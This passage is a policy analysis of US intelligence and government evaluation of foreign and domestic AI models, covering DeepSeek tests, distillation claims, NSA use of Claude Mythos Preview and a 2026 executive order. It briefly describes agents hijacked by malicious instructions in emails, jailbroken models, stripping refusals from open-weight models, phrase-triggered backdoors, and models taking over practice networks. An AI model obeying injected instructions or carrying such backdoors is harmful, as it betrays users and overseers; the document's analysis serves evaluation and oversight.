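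DeepSeek put the cost of the chip time at $5.6 million, assuming a rent of $2 an hour, and said that this excluded earlier research and experiments. An analyst who took that figure as DeepSeek's whole budget would underestimate the resources behind the model, but dismissing it as propaganda would mean underestimating the company's engineers.

DeepSeek's published model also does not show how the company obtained its chips. The House Select Committee on China concluded in 2025 that DeepSeek had relied at least partly on restricted American chips, according to The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*. That alone does not prove smuggling, because Nvidia could lawfully sell the H800 to China until the US government tightened its rules in October 2023. Purchase records or an informant could settle the question.

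### The 2025 and 2026 threat assessments

ODNI published its 2025 assessment two months after DeepSeek became famous, and covered AI mainly in a passage on Chinese technology. It judged that China "almost certainly" had a national strategy to displace the United States as the world's most influential AI power by 2030. ODNI's analytic standards define "almost certainly" as a probability of at least 95 per cent. The judgement could be made largely from public sources, since the Chinese government had published a plan in 2017 to lead the world in AI by 2030.

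In the rest of the AI passage, ODNI described a boom in Chinese generative AI and said that Chinese companies already led the world in voice and image recognition, video analysis and mass surveillance. It thought the Chinese military "probably" planned to use language models to spread deceptive information, create fake news and support cyberattacks. "Probably" is a much weaker claim, covering probabilities from 55 to 80 per cent. The passage did not name DeepSeek.

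In March 2026 ODNI gave AI its own heading in a section on technological challenges, ahead of the chapters on individual regions. It called China "the most capable competitor" and repeated China's 2030 aim, this time without a qualifier such as "probably". It attributed China's progress in spreading AI at home and abroad to its talent, data, government funding and foreign partnerships. It also noted AI's use in recent wars and stressed that humans must keep control of it.

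Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) found AI far more prominent in ODNI's new assessment than in the previous two, but noted that ODNI had dropped almost all discussion of AI in disinformation and election interference. A change in the threat doesn't easily explain the omission, since the article describes AI-made disinformation as spreading. It also reports that the Trump administration had meanwhile dismantled government efforts against misinformation, which suggests that policy influenced the choice of subjects but does not prove that officials ordered the change.

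Tulsi Gabbard, then the DNI, told a House committee that she was presenting the intelligence community's assessments, not her personal views (Gabbard 2026, *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to HPSCI*). The day before, she had told senators that AI innovation would probably make cyber threats grow faster, according to IANS's *Global rivalry, AI, and missiles reshape threat landscape*.

Neither year's AI passage estimates how many months China trails the United States or assesses a particular frontier model, so the judgements are hard to score later. A forecast that a Chinese developer had a 70 per cent chance of matching a named American model within a year could be scored against the result, whereas "robust progress" fits almost any outcome. The National Intelligence Council offered policymakers more information in a classified setting, so the classified assessments may be more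 exact.

The 2026 assessment also soon went out of date. It used information available up to 14 March, and Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April. A yearly publication is poorly suited to a field where a new model can change how officials view hacking within weeks.

### What officials expected before DeepSeek

DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model on 20 January 2025, with weights that anyone could download. A week later, Nvidia's market value fell by almost $600 billion in a day, and President Trump called the model a wake-up call for American industry.

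Intelligence analysts may not have shared the market's surprise. In the October 2024 memorandum, Biden had warned that competitors were working hard to catch up with America's head start in AI. ODNI's 2024 assessment described AI as "moving into its industrial age", according to Defense One, but its examples were mainly surveillance, fake content and possible new chemical weapons. These documents show that officials took Chinese AI seriously, but not whether anyone predicted that a Chinese company would soon release a cheap reasoning model close to the American frontier.

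### What CAISI's tests found

CAISI could test DeepSeek's models without a human source inside the company because DeepSeek had published the weights. It compared three of them (R1, the updated R1-0528, and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks, according to CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*. CAISI published the results on 30 September 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that DeepSeek's models lagged behind the US models in performance, cost, security and adoption.

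The American models did better on nearly every benchmark, with the largest gaps in software engineering and cybersecurity, as Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek* reported. BABL AI's *U.S. Evaluation Finds China’s DeepSeek AI Models Lagging, Risky* gives these figures:

| Measure | CAISI's finding |
|---|---|
| Agent hijacking | R1-0528 was 12 times as likely as the US models to follow malicious instructions |
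| Jailbreaking | DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of malicious requests, the US models with 8 per cent |
| Chinese Communist Party narratives | DeepSeek's models echoed them four times as often |
| Cost | One US model was 35 per cent cheaper on average than DeepSeek's best, at similar performance |
| Adoption | Use of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000 per cent since January 2025 |

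An AI agent is hijacked when it obeys a malicious instruction in material it is working on, such as an email. In CAISI's simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing messages, ran malware and stole data. This is a serious finding for a company choosing a model to handle its customers' emails. However, readers can't tell from the ratio how often hijacking succeeded, because rates of 60 and 5 per cent would give the same ratio as 6 and 0.5 per cent.

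CAISI's jailbreaking test used a common trick for getting round a model's refusals. The result matters most to companies that offer DeepSeek's models to the public, and less for a skilled attacker, who could download an open-weight model, such as DeepSeek's or OpenAI's gpt-oss, and train the refusals away. Adoption of DeepSeek's models grew by nearly 1,000 per cent, to almost eleven times the starting level, but DeepSeek was little known outside China when the count began.

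CAISI carried out the evaluation under the AI Action Plan and called the Chinese models "adversary AI", according to South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025). The label shows that the evaluation was not neutral advice for buyers, and a reader might reasonably ask whether CAISI chose comparisons that favoured American companies. But independent researchers could download the same weights and repeat most of the tests, which they could not do with a classified finding.

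The tests gave a detailed picture of DeepSeek's released models without secret sources, but they could not show what the company was withholding or how the Chinese government used its products. The Cipher Brief cites an analysis by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish think tank, that connects DeepSeek with the modernisation of Chinese military healthcare, a kind of connection that a benchmark score would not reveal.

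Backdoors are even harder to detect. A developer could train a model to write secure code except when a prompt contains a certain phrase. CAISI could run the model millions of times without trying that phrase, but a spy inside the company might learn it in one conversation. Secret collection would help CAISI's testers most in cases like this, if they were allowed to know what to look for.

By late 2026 the main concern had moved from DeepSeek's weaknesses to the hacking abilities of a newer Chinese model. Two House committees began a joint investigation in April and published their findings on 20 November, as announced in the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026). According to the full text published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), NIST had identified a model from the Chinese company Zhipu as the most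 cyber-capable open-weight model released so far. An American developer, unnamed in the chairmen's foreword, reported in September that Zhipu's model could build complete cyberattacks on its own about as well as Claude Mythos Preview. That developer competes with Zhipu, so NIST's separate finding is valuable support, although NIST compared Zhipu's model only with other open-weight models.

### The evidence for distillation

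The same House committees attribute much of China's "apparent progress" to abilities extracted from American models through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. If the answers include the original model's reasoning steps, the new model can learn from those too. The traffic may look like ordinary customer use to the company that owns the original model.

Developers often distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The American complaint is that rivals distil US models in violation of the terms of service and under false identities. The House committees wrote that federal investigations had found major Chinese developers using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to harvest the models' answers.

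In February 2026, Anthropic published the most detailed public accusation. It said DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed the accounts to the three companies through internet addresses, account details and other technical traces, sometimes with support from industry partners.

Such logs are good evidence that somebody was collecting answers systematically. The accounts averaged nearly 700 exchanges each, and coordinated accounts asking similar questions are hard to explain as ordinary use. The attribution is harder to check because outsiders have not seen the logs, and Anthropic benefits commercially from restrictions on its rivals. Intelligence agencies could strengthen or weaken the case if they had intercepted the Chinese companies' internal messages.

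The logs are weaker evidence of how much distillation contributed to the finished models. Anthropic attributed only about 150,000 of the exchanges to DeepSeek, less than 1 per cent of the total. If each exchange averaged 1,000 tokens, they would total 150 million tokens, or about a hundred-thousandth of the text that DeepSeek used to train V3.

A small amount of well-chosen data can improve a model. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples to pass on much of R1's reasoning ability to smaller models, so 150,000 exchanges could help with a particular skill. To measure the effect properly, an analyst would need either DeepSeek's training records or to train the same model with and without the copied answers. The published evidence that distillation happened is much stronger than the evidence that it explains much of China's progress.

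Blocking a Chinese company's accounts on American AI models should slow the company down if its abilities come mainly from those models' answers, but will achieve little if they come mainly from its own engineers. In the second case, officials who expected the block to work will underrate the company's next model.

### Do the agencies underrate foreign progress?

The House committees think officials have been complacent. They wrote that the assumption of a safe six-month American lead "no longer holds" in critical areas, particularly cybersecurity. But their main example in the foreword is Zhipu's model, which reportedly matched Claude Mythos Preview five months after Anthropic judged Mythos too dangerous for general release. That gap is only a month shorter than the assumed lead, and American developers had improved their models in the meantime.

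"Safely" is the more important word in the committees' claim, because Anthropic could restrict access to Mythos Preview but anyone could download Zhipu's model. The committees estimate that removing that model's safeguards would cost a few thousand dollars in computing. A short American lead gives defenders only a few months to repair their systems before a comparable ability is freely available.

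Models behind the frontier can also do damage. In late September and early October 2026, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. Public reports cited by the committees say the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. An assessment that only measured how far DeepSeek lagged behind the best American model would have been a poor way to judge this danger.

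The same problem applies to military use. Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official, told The Cipher Brief that once models are "good enough", the advantage goes to whoever deploys them fastest and connects them to real operations. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026) likewise describes Chinese developers as short of resources, guided by government policy, and competing on measures other than frontier capability. ODNI's 2026 emphasis on adoption fits this view better than a simple ranking of models would.

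None of this proves that the intelligence agencies underrated China. The chairmen's foreword does not attribute the six-month assumption to the agencies, and ODNI's public assessments contain no such figure. The National Interest (2026) praised the 2026 assessment's treatment of the cyber landscape but criticised it for hedging on specific ongoing cyber operations. That criticism of the public document is fair, but it does not establish whether the classified versions hedge as much.

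### Do threat assessments feed a race?

Officials might instead overstate foreign progress, or describe it in a way that encourages both countries to take more risks. ODNI wrote in 2026 that AI leadership gives the United States a "first-mover advantage" and that other powers' progress threatens it. A developer could use this to argue against safety rules that might delay a release. In *2026 US Annual Threat Assessment*, Kozlowskyj (2026) expected ODNI's assessment to pressure the government to reconsider research cuts and invest in AI and chips.

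Jay Clayton, who as DNI also took charge of domestic AI policy in October 2026, has linked espionage to the AI race more directly. After prosecutors accused a Saudi software engineer at OpenAI of hiding a recording device in an office, Clayton said the case showed why winning the "global super intelligence race" was a national security matter. *Trump Admin, US Businesses ‘Need To Be Wary’ Of AI Espionage* (Frudd, 2026) also quotes him as saying that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea all have significant technical capability. The accusation is a good reason to search meeting rooms for recording devices, but developing AI faster would not prevent this kind of spying. Grouping the four countries together hides the large differences in their AI programs, though ODNI had singled out China as the most capable in its written assessment.

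Chinese state media go further. People's Daily Online's *From dark money campaigns to official narratives* (2026) presents American warnings as hype and links them to a lobbying campaign. It cites a Wired article by Taylor Lorenz about Build American AI, a group that paid for messages promoting AI and raising fears about China. The group is connected to a political fund with money from major technology investors. The Chinese government has an obvious interest in this argument, and lobbying does not make an intelligence judgement false. But the campaign does show that some people have a financial reason to exaggerate the threat.

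Section 4(e) may also bias the work toward threats, because it calls for analysis of foreign AI and policies that pose one. Findings that China was tightening its safety rules, or that a feared project had failed, would also be useful to anyone deciding how fast to move. The section allows such findings but does not call for them.

Better intelligence can slow an arms race as well as speed it up. In the late 1950s, American politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. Satellite photographs then revealed far fewer long-range Soviet missiles than earlier estimates had predicted, and by September 1961 the intelligence community had cut its estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. AI capabilities are harder to measure by satellite, but a well-sourced finding that a rival was further behind than expected could have a similar effect if officials were willing to share it.

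### Who receives the findings

Section 4(e) requires the Secretary of State, in consultation with the DNI, to develop a strategy to engage allies and share findings with them "as appropriate". It names no other route for sharing. Under this section, an ally could therefore have a clearer claim to an ODNI finding than CAISI, which tests the same foreign models. The section does not bar the DNI from sharing findings with CAISI, and the 2025 Action Plan supports doing so, but CAISI would still have to meet clearance and need-to-know rules.

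The main readers of intelligence assessments are in government. *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026), ODNI's press release on the assessment, lists the President, his Cabinet, policymakers and members of the armed forces as readers. Congress receives the public version and can ask for classified briefings. The two House committees received such briefings during their investigation, and their published findings have a classified annex.

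Section 4(e) does not list AI developers as recipients. They may receive threat intelligence through the security partnerships in section 4(c), which are voluntary and meant to protect the developers' own technology. Government Executive (2026) describes closer relationships with AI companies, but these are meant to get new models to national security staff faster, so they do not oblige the agencies to share what they know about China. A developer might learn that a foreign group was attacking its accounts without learning how close that group was to releasing its own model.

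Some findings reach people without clearances. The NSA, CISA and the FBI issued a joint advisory in September 2026, which the House committees used in their investigation of Chinese models. A company can learn more about which model to avoid from CAISI's published evaluations, because they name the models and give the measurements. But both the advisory and the evaluations depend on Chinese developers continuing to release their models' weights. The committees cite reports that Beijing has considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models. If it did, CAISI would have less to test, and American officials would depend more on secret intelligence they may be unable to share.

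## The NSA's use of Claude Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview, the American model that the House committees compared with Zhipu's, reportedly reached the NSA within two weeks of its launch. Anthropic announced it on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public, because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Instead, through a programme called Project Glasswing, the company gave it to about 40 organisations so that they could repair their systems before attackers had similar tools. Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase were among the launch partners, and by late May the programme had grown to roughly 200 organisations in 15 countries, according to IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims*.

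Anthropic also briefed CISA, the Commerce Department and others on the model's risks and benefits. A company official described these briefings in Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026), but would not say whether the Pentagon had received one.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon had moved in February to cut off Anthropic and make its suppliers do the same. It wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", while Anthropic insisted on excluding mass domestic surveillance and the development of autonomous weapons. The Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk", and the dispute went to court. Because the NSA is part of the Pentagon, it seemed to have less freedom to use Anthropic's models than a civilian agency.

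On 19 April, however, two unnamed sources told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the NSA was using Mythos Preview. One of them said other parts of the Pentagon were using it too. Reuters could not immediately verify the report. In May, Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026) and Government Executive (2026) cited several people who confirmed the NSA's access. Both articles drew on Nextgov/FCW's reporting, so they count as one further confirmation.

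The NSA's use of the model is less clear. Most organisations in the programme were searching their own networks for flaws. On 5 June, *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* (Ferreira, 2026) relayed another outlet's anonymously sourced report that the NSA was using the model to hack foreign targets, with about six Anthropic engineers working inside the agency. Neither of the limits that Anthropic had defended against the Pentagon obviously rules out foreign hacking, so the claim is compatible with the company's stated position.

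The NSA and Cyber Command, both under General Joshua Rudd, also worked together that spring to judge which commercial models were suitable for top-secret networks. This task differs from using a model to look for flaws. The evaluators would need to know, for example, whether a model can run without a connection to its developer and whether it can follow need-to-know rules.

### Warner's statement

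Senator Mark Warner, then vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, publicly mentioned the NSA's tests on 11 June 2026. He said the head of the NSA and Cyber Command had told him that the model "broke into almost all of our classified systems, not in weeks but in hours". This wording comes from *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities in Classified US Government Systems, Official Says*, an Associated Press story published by SecurityWeek.

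Warner made the remark at an open Senate Banking Committee hearing on AI and the economy. Security Affairs' *Anthropic’s Mythos AI broke into almost all NSA classified systems in hours* wrongly places it at an Intelligence Committee hearing, which would suggest that senators were questioning the NSA. The four witnesses listed on the Banking Committee's *AI and the American Dream* (2026) page represented a technology trade association, the Hudson Institute, the American Enterprise Institute and the AI Now Institute, not the NSA. The page has no transcript, but PBS News published video of the hearing with Huamani's (2026) *Senate Banking Committee holds hearing on artificial intelligence*.

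Warner used the story to argue that the government should require tests of frontier models before release. *The NSA Didn't Say Mythos Hacked America*, a Virtual Uncle blog post and a weak source for exact wording, quotes him as adding "thank God it was Anthropic" and warning against relying on a less ethical chief executive to test voluntarily. He had also criticised the Pentagon's treatment of the company, in a statement that the Hampton Roads Messenger published as *Warner Condemns Pentagon Pressure Campaign Targeting Anthropic*. He therefore had a reason to choose the most striking version of what he had heard, though this does not make his account false.

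Government Executive reported that Rudd had briefed Warner and the committee's chairman, Tom Cotton, on Mythos by May. If that briefing was the source, Warner was referring to Mythos Preview, not its successor, Mythos 5, which appeared in June. He was also summarising from memory a general's account of other people's technical work.

The NSA never publicly confirmed the statement and declined to comment to the Associated Press. On 23 June an unnamed US official gave the AP a more limited account, saying that Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had tested the model together under Project Glasswing and that it had identified flaws in highly sensitive government systems within hours. The official added that the model had not necessarily exploited the flaws in that time.

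By then the quotation had spread online as "NSA confirms". Shashank Joshi, the defence editor of The Economist, had quoted Warner accurately in an article. On 21 June he said that social media users had taken the line out of context. He later relayed a US official's view that Warner had misunderstood Rudd. According to the official, Rudd said "hours, not weeks" about a red-team exercise on internal networks. SAN's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened* also rejects the idea that an AI attacked the agency.

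### What the test could show

Warner's "broke into" implies that the model gained access, while the unnamed official claimed only that it had found weaknesses quickly. This difference matters, since many flaws that look exploitable turn out to be harmless because something else blocks the attack.

The meaning of the result also depends on where the test began. Classified networks are normally separate from the internet, so the testers had to bring the model inside or build a copy of the network. A model that starts inside with an ordinary user's login skips what may be a foreign attacker's hardest step. Such a test would show what a disloyal employee, or a spy who had already got in, could do with the model's help, but not that anyone could break in from abroad. IBTimes UK describes a drill on government networks, whereas Virtual Uncle assumes that the NSA used replicas. Neither offers a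 document to support its version.

"Almost all of our classified systems" is also ambiguous. "Our" could mean the NSA's systems, the intelligence community's or the whole government's, and "almost all" could refer to a few systems or hundreds. No official has said whether defenders were trying to stop the model, how much its human operators helped, or how long the same team would have needed with an older model. If the team could have broken in almost as quickly with its usual tools, the result would be stronger evidence of weaknesses in the networks than of Mythos Preview's abilities.

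Outside experts thought this quite possible. *Mythos Finds Security Flaws on Govt Systems, Experts Warn Against Hype* (2026), from the security advisory firm IANS, stresses that AI speeds up the discovery of bugs in old and custom-built systems that are hard to modernise. IANS advisers recommend dividing networks into isolated sections and improving detection now, while planning longer-term upgrades. In a letter asking the government to lift its June restrictions on Mythos 5, more than 100 security experts and executives said Anthropic's Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". Their request gave them a reason to play down the danger, but many said they regularly used other models for similar work.

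Even the official's cautious version would be serious, because it would mean that the government's most protected networks contained flaws an AI model could find in an afternoon. A foreign intelligence service that got a similar model inside those networks could find them too.

### The British results for the same model

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that does similar work to CAISI, published its own tests of Mythos Preview in April 2026. One set used capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to exploit practice software to recover hidden text. Mythos Preview solved 73 per cent of the expert-level tasks, none of which any model could complete before April 2025, according to AISI.

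AISI also gave the model a simulated company network to take over, a 32-step exercise that the institute estimated would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it.

| | The NSA's test | AISI's network test |
|---|---|---|
| Target | "Almost all" classified systems, according to Warner | One simulated company network |
| Result | Break-ins within hours (Warner), or flaws found within hours (unnamed official) | Complete takeover in 3 of 10 attempts |
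| Starting point | Not public | Access to the network, with instructions to attack |
| Active defenders | Not public | None |
| Comparison | Not public | Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 |

With three successes in ten attempts, Mythos Preview's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. The average number of steps completed is more informative because it also counts progress in failed attempts. On that measure, Mythos Preview was clearly better than Anthropic's previous best model, though the older model still got halfway through.

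AISI warned that its practice network had no active defenders or defensive tools and that the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. It therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. The results make it plausible that the model could quickly take over a weakly protected network from the inside, but they do not support the claim that almost every classified system would fall. Outsiders can judge how far the British results apply because AISI published its test conditions.

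### Which civilian agencies had the model

CISA did not have Mythos Preview when the NSA started using it. On 21 April, two sources told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that CISA was not among the organisations with access. CAISI was reportedly already testing the model, and the Treasury was negotiating for it. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, was among the officials negotiating wider access for civilian agencies.

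CISA received full access around the second week of June, about two months after the launch, according to a US official and another person cited in Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026). The official said Cairncross's office had not yet set clear rules for how CISA should use the model. AISI, a British civilian agency, had studied the model and published its results in April, well before CISA, its main American counterpart in cyber defence, received full access.

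Secrecy does not explain this delay well. Mythos Preview was a commercial product that private companies were using without security clearances, and Anthropic had told CISA about the model's abilities. Classification could have stopped the NSA from sharing what it found with the model, but it did not stop CISA from running the model itself.

The government's dispute with Anthropic probably mattered more. President Trump had told the whole government to stop using the company's products, so a civilian agency that wanted Mythos Preview needed either an exception or a change of policy. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported in mid-April that the White House and Anthropic were discussing federal use of the model. The following day, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, met the White House chief of staff and the Treasury Secretary,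 and sources expected the next steps to involve departments other than the Pentagon. House members also connected the two issues when they asked Anthropic at a closed briefing about CISA's access and the effect of the supply chain designation, CyberScoop reported. The dispute can't be the whole explanation, since the NSA belonged to the department that had blacklisted Anthropic and apparently got the model anyway, by means that are not public.

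Access also depended on Anthropic, which decided which organisations to admit and did not include CISA on its first list. Neither Anthropic nor CISA would comment, so outsiders cannot tell whether the company turned the agency down, was waiting for White House approval, or never received a request.

CISA was also short of staff and money. It had lost more than a third of its workforce, and the administration proposed cutting its budget by up to another $707 million. Its acting director, Nick Andersen, told lawmakers that its resources were "more limited than I would like". The model's price was unlikely to be an obstacle. At the prices IBTimes UK gives, $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, an agency could feed in a billion tokens of code and get back 100 million tokens of analysis for $37,500. It would then need specialists to check the reported flaws, find the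 software's owners and get the flaws fixed. A shortage of specialists might have made CISA slower to ask for the model or less able to use it. But CISA could hardly have rebuilt its workforce between April and June, so a decision by the White House or Anthropic better explains the change.

Those two months mattered because critical infrastructure operators often turn to CISA for threat information and advice on which repairs are most urgent. Government Executive reported that these operators were themselves competing for access to Mythos Preview. A large bank in Project Glasswing could use the model to search its own code, but a small water utility outside the programme depended on CISA, which did not have the model either.

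### The NSA's double interest

A model such as Mythos Preview finds software flaws that the NSA could either exploit abroad or report so they can be fixed. The agency usually can't do both for long, because a fix protects everyone who runs the software, including the agency's targets.

The US government decides such cases through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. Its public charter, which the White House released in November 2017, covers flaws that are newly discovered and not publicly known. It sets out these steps:

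1. The agency that has the flaw submits it to a secretariat, which the NSA runs, and recommends disclosing it or keeping it secret.
2. The secretariat notifies the other agencies within one business day.
3. An agency with an interest in the flaw has five business days to agree or object.
4. If agencies disagree, their experts have seven business days to look for a compromise.
5. If they fail, the Equities Review Board, which is due to meet monthly, decides by consensus or by a vote. An agency that disputes the result can take it to the National Security Council.

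The board has to consider how many people use the product, how much harm an attacker could do, how likely others are to find the flaw, and how useful the flaw is for intelligence or law enforcement. If the board chooses disclosure, the government should tell the manufacturer within seven business days where possible. If the board keeps the flaw secret, it reviews the decision every year.

Ten departments and agencies sit on the board, including civilian departments such as Commerce and Homeland Security. The charter allows exceptions for sensitive operations and for agreements with foreign or private partners. However, the process covers individual flaws in products, not a model's general skill at finding them, so it would not have obliged the NSA to tell CISA how well Mythos Preview performed on classified networks.

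Large numbers of new flaws could also overwhelm the process. The government disclosed 39 flaws through it in 2023, according to the first public figures, which did not include the number it kept. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws between April and late May 2026. Most of those did not concern the government, because companies found them in their own software and could repair them. Mozilla, for example, fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser. But if the NSA alone submitted 1,000 flaws a year and agencies disputed all of them, the board would have to settle about 83 at each monthly meeting.

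Better models also weaken the case for keeping a flaw secret. In 2017 RAND studied more than 200 secret flaws and estimated that outsiders discovered about 5.7 per cent of them each year. At that rate, a flaw has about a 75 per cent chance of staying secret for five years. If widely available AI models raised the yearly rate to a hypothetical 40 per cent, the chance would fall to about 8 per cent. As the rate rises, an agency that keeps a flaw gets less use out of it and runs a greater risk that a criminal or foreign spy will find it before the manufacturer does.

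The NSA has both disclosed and withheld software flaws in the past. In January 2020 it reported a serious Windows flaw to Microsoft and publicly took credit. It had kept an earlier Windows flaw secret for years, until hackers obtained the NSA's tool for exploiting it. The NSA then warned Microsoft, which issued a fix in March 2017, but many users had not installed it by that May, when the WannaCry attack used the flaw to disrupt British hospitals and many other organisations.

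### Should the NSA judge these models?

In May 2026, Representative Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, called the NSA the place "where our real computational brains are" and said it would be "insane" not to give it the most capable hacking tools. He was arguing for early access a month before Warner spoke, so his remarks do not corroborate the claim about classified systems.

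The NSA's hacking experience and its duty to protect national security systems support Himes's argument, but they also give the agency an interest in the outcome. An agency that wants a model for its own operations may prefer a restricted release, which keeps the tool away from its targets, even when wider access would help ordinary defenders. It might also judge a useful supplier too leniently, particularly if the supplier's engineers work in its offices. Either bias could arise without bad faith. There is no public evidence that either affected the NSA's view of Mythos Preview, but outsiders could not detect such a bias from a classified result. For example, the most alarming official claim about the model reached the public in one sentence from Senator Warner, and nobody without access to the test could check it.

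A civilian evaluator would also have conflicts of interest, since the Commerce Department's job includes promoting American industry. In May, The Washington Post reported that Commerce officials were resisting a White House proposal to put an AI evaluation centre inside the intelligence community. Himes thought Commerce should have a role as well. Splitting evaluations between CAISI and the NSA, as Biden's memorandum had done, would work only if the NSA told CAISI enough to correct a mistaken public finding.

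The June 2026 order gave the NSA director a formal role in judging models but did not settle the argument in Congress. In an August letter, Sen. Mark Warner and four other Democratic senators asked the administration to explain the roles of the NSA, CAISI and CISA in evaluating models, whether independent experts could take part, and how a company could challenge a finding (Sen. Mark Warner's office, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). By November, Warner was due to become chairman of the Intelligence Committee and wanted a law requiring companies to disclose AI vulnerabilities (Walsh, *Sen. Mark Warner doesn't believe rogue AI or a foreign actors are*, 2026). If companies had to report to CISA directly, the agency would depend less on what the NSA was allowed to share.

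## The classified benchmark and voluntary early access

President Trump gave the NSA director a formal role in judging AI models on 2 June 2026, nine days before Senator Warner spoke about the Mythos Preview test. Section 3 of his order called for a classified benchmark of models' hacking ability and a voluntary arrangement for early government access to the strongest ones, both by 1 August. Earlier drafts gave the government 90 days with a model, and the final order gave it 30, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*, which describes the shorter period as a compromise between officials worried about national security and officials opposed to regulation. An early draft would have made the reviews compulsory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

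### Who builds the benchmark and who decides

The Federal Register text gives more officials a part in designing the benchmark than in applying it:

| Official | Designing the benchmark and the access arrangement | Deciding whether a model is covered |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury Secretary | Joint lead | No stated role |
| NSA director, for the Secretary of War | Joint lead | Decides |
| CISA director, for the Secretary of Homeland Security | Joint lead | Consulted |
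| National Cyber Director | Consulted | Consulted |
| President's science adviser | Consulted | Consulted |
| NIST director, for the Secretary of Commerce | Consulted | No stated role |
| Other Department of War representatives | Not named | Consulted as appropriate |

The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, can therefore comment on the benchmark's design but has no stated role in using it. The Treasury's absence from the last column is odder, because the department jointly leads the design work and leads the order's clearinghouse for software flaws. The NSA director may still ask either department for its view.

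The order does not explain why the NSA director decides. The obvious reasons are the NSA's hacking experience and its knowledge of unreported flaws, but its own interest in using the models is a reason for caution. The law firm Ropes & Gray considers it significant that an intelligence agency, rather than a civilian body such as NIST, was chosen to lead the evaluation of commercial AI. The firm adds that a foreign developer might face objections at home if it submitted a model to an American signals intelligence agency.

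The order also leaves unclear what the NSA director determines. It tells the agencies to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", then says that "such a determination" belongs to the director. The phrase could mean the threshold, the decision on each model, or both. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reads it as both, and objects that the same official will set the standard and judge which models meet it.

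### Setting the threshold

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. The order doesn't specify either, and the Congressional Research Service noted in July that the order also did not define a covered frontier model. Officials could pick a fixed task, such as taking over a particular practice network. They could also compare each new model with the best one already on the market, or measure how much time the new model saves a skilled hacker.

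If the benchmark uses a fixed task, nearly every new model will eventually pass, and the NSA will have to review all of them. Raising the standard over time could keep the workload steady, but a model that counted as dangerous one year might escape review the next, even if most hospitals were no better defended. The order tells the agencies to "maintain" the benchmark as well as develop it, so they can adjust the threshold.

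The result also depends on how many attempts a model gets. Mythos Preview took over AISI's practice network in 3 of 10 attempts. If its true success rate was 30 per cent, it would usually fail a test that allowed one attempt, but would have about an 83 per cent chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of succeeding at least once in five. An attacker may need only one success, so a sensible threshold has to specify the number of attempts, the computing budget and the tools the model may use.

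### When the 30 days begin and end

A participating developer gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before its planned release "to other trusted partners". These are organisations, such as critical infrastructure operators, that receive the model early to strengthen their defences. The word "other" implies that the government is the first trusted partner.

Many summaries describe this as 30 days before public release. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026), for instance, says the order asks companies to share previews before the models "are released to the public". The difference would have mattered for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released on 7 April only to selected organisations. Under the order's wording, government access could have begun on 8 March. If the 30 days were counted back from a public release, they might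 never have started.

Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer could offer three days. The order sets no minimum or maximum time between release to partners and release to the public. It also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer could not sue under it if officials asked for a second month.

The developer and the government are supposed to choose the trusted partners together, but the order has no criteria for doing so. A bank that gets the model a month before its competitors can repair its software first. Juan Londoño, an analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute quoted by Tom's Hardware, warned that the government could use such powers against companies in conflict with the administration.

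### One model's path through the process

In a hypothetical example, a developer plans to give a model called Larch to 50 partner companies on 1 March 2027 and to the public on 1 April.

In December, while Larch is still in development, the developer asks the government whether it will count as a covered model. The NSA has to run the benchmark to answer, so it needs some access to Larch before the 30-day period for covered models begins. The order does not specify how the developer would provide it. The developer might host the model on its own servers or deliver a copy to a secure government facility. Either way, the NSA learns how Larch scored on each task, how it solved the ones it passed, and perhaps which flaws it found without help that the agency had kept secret.

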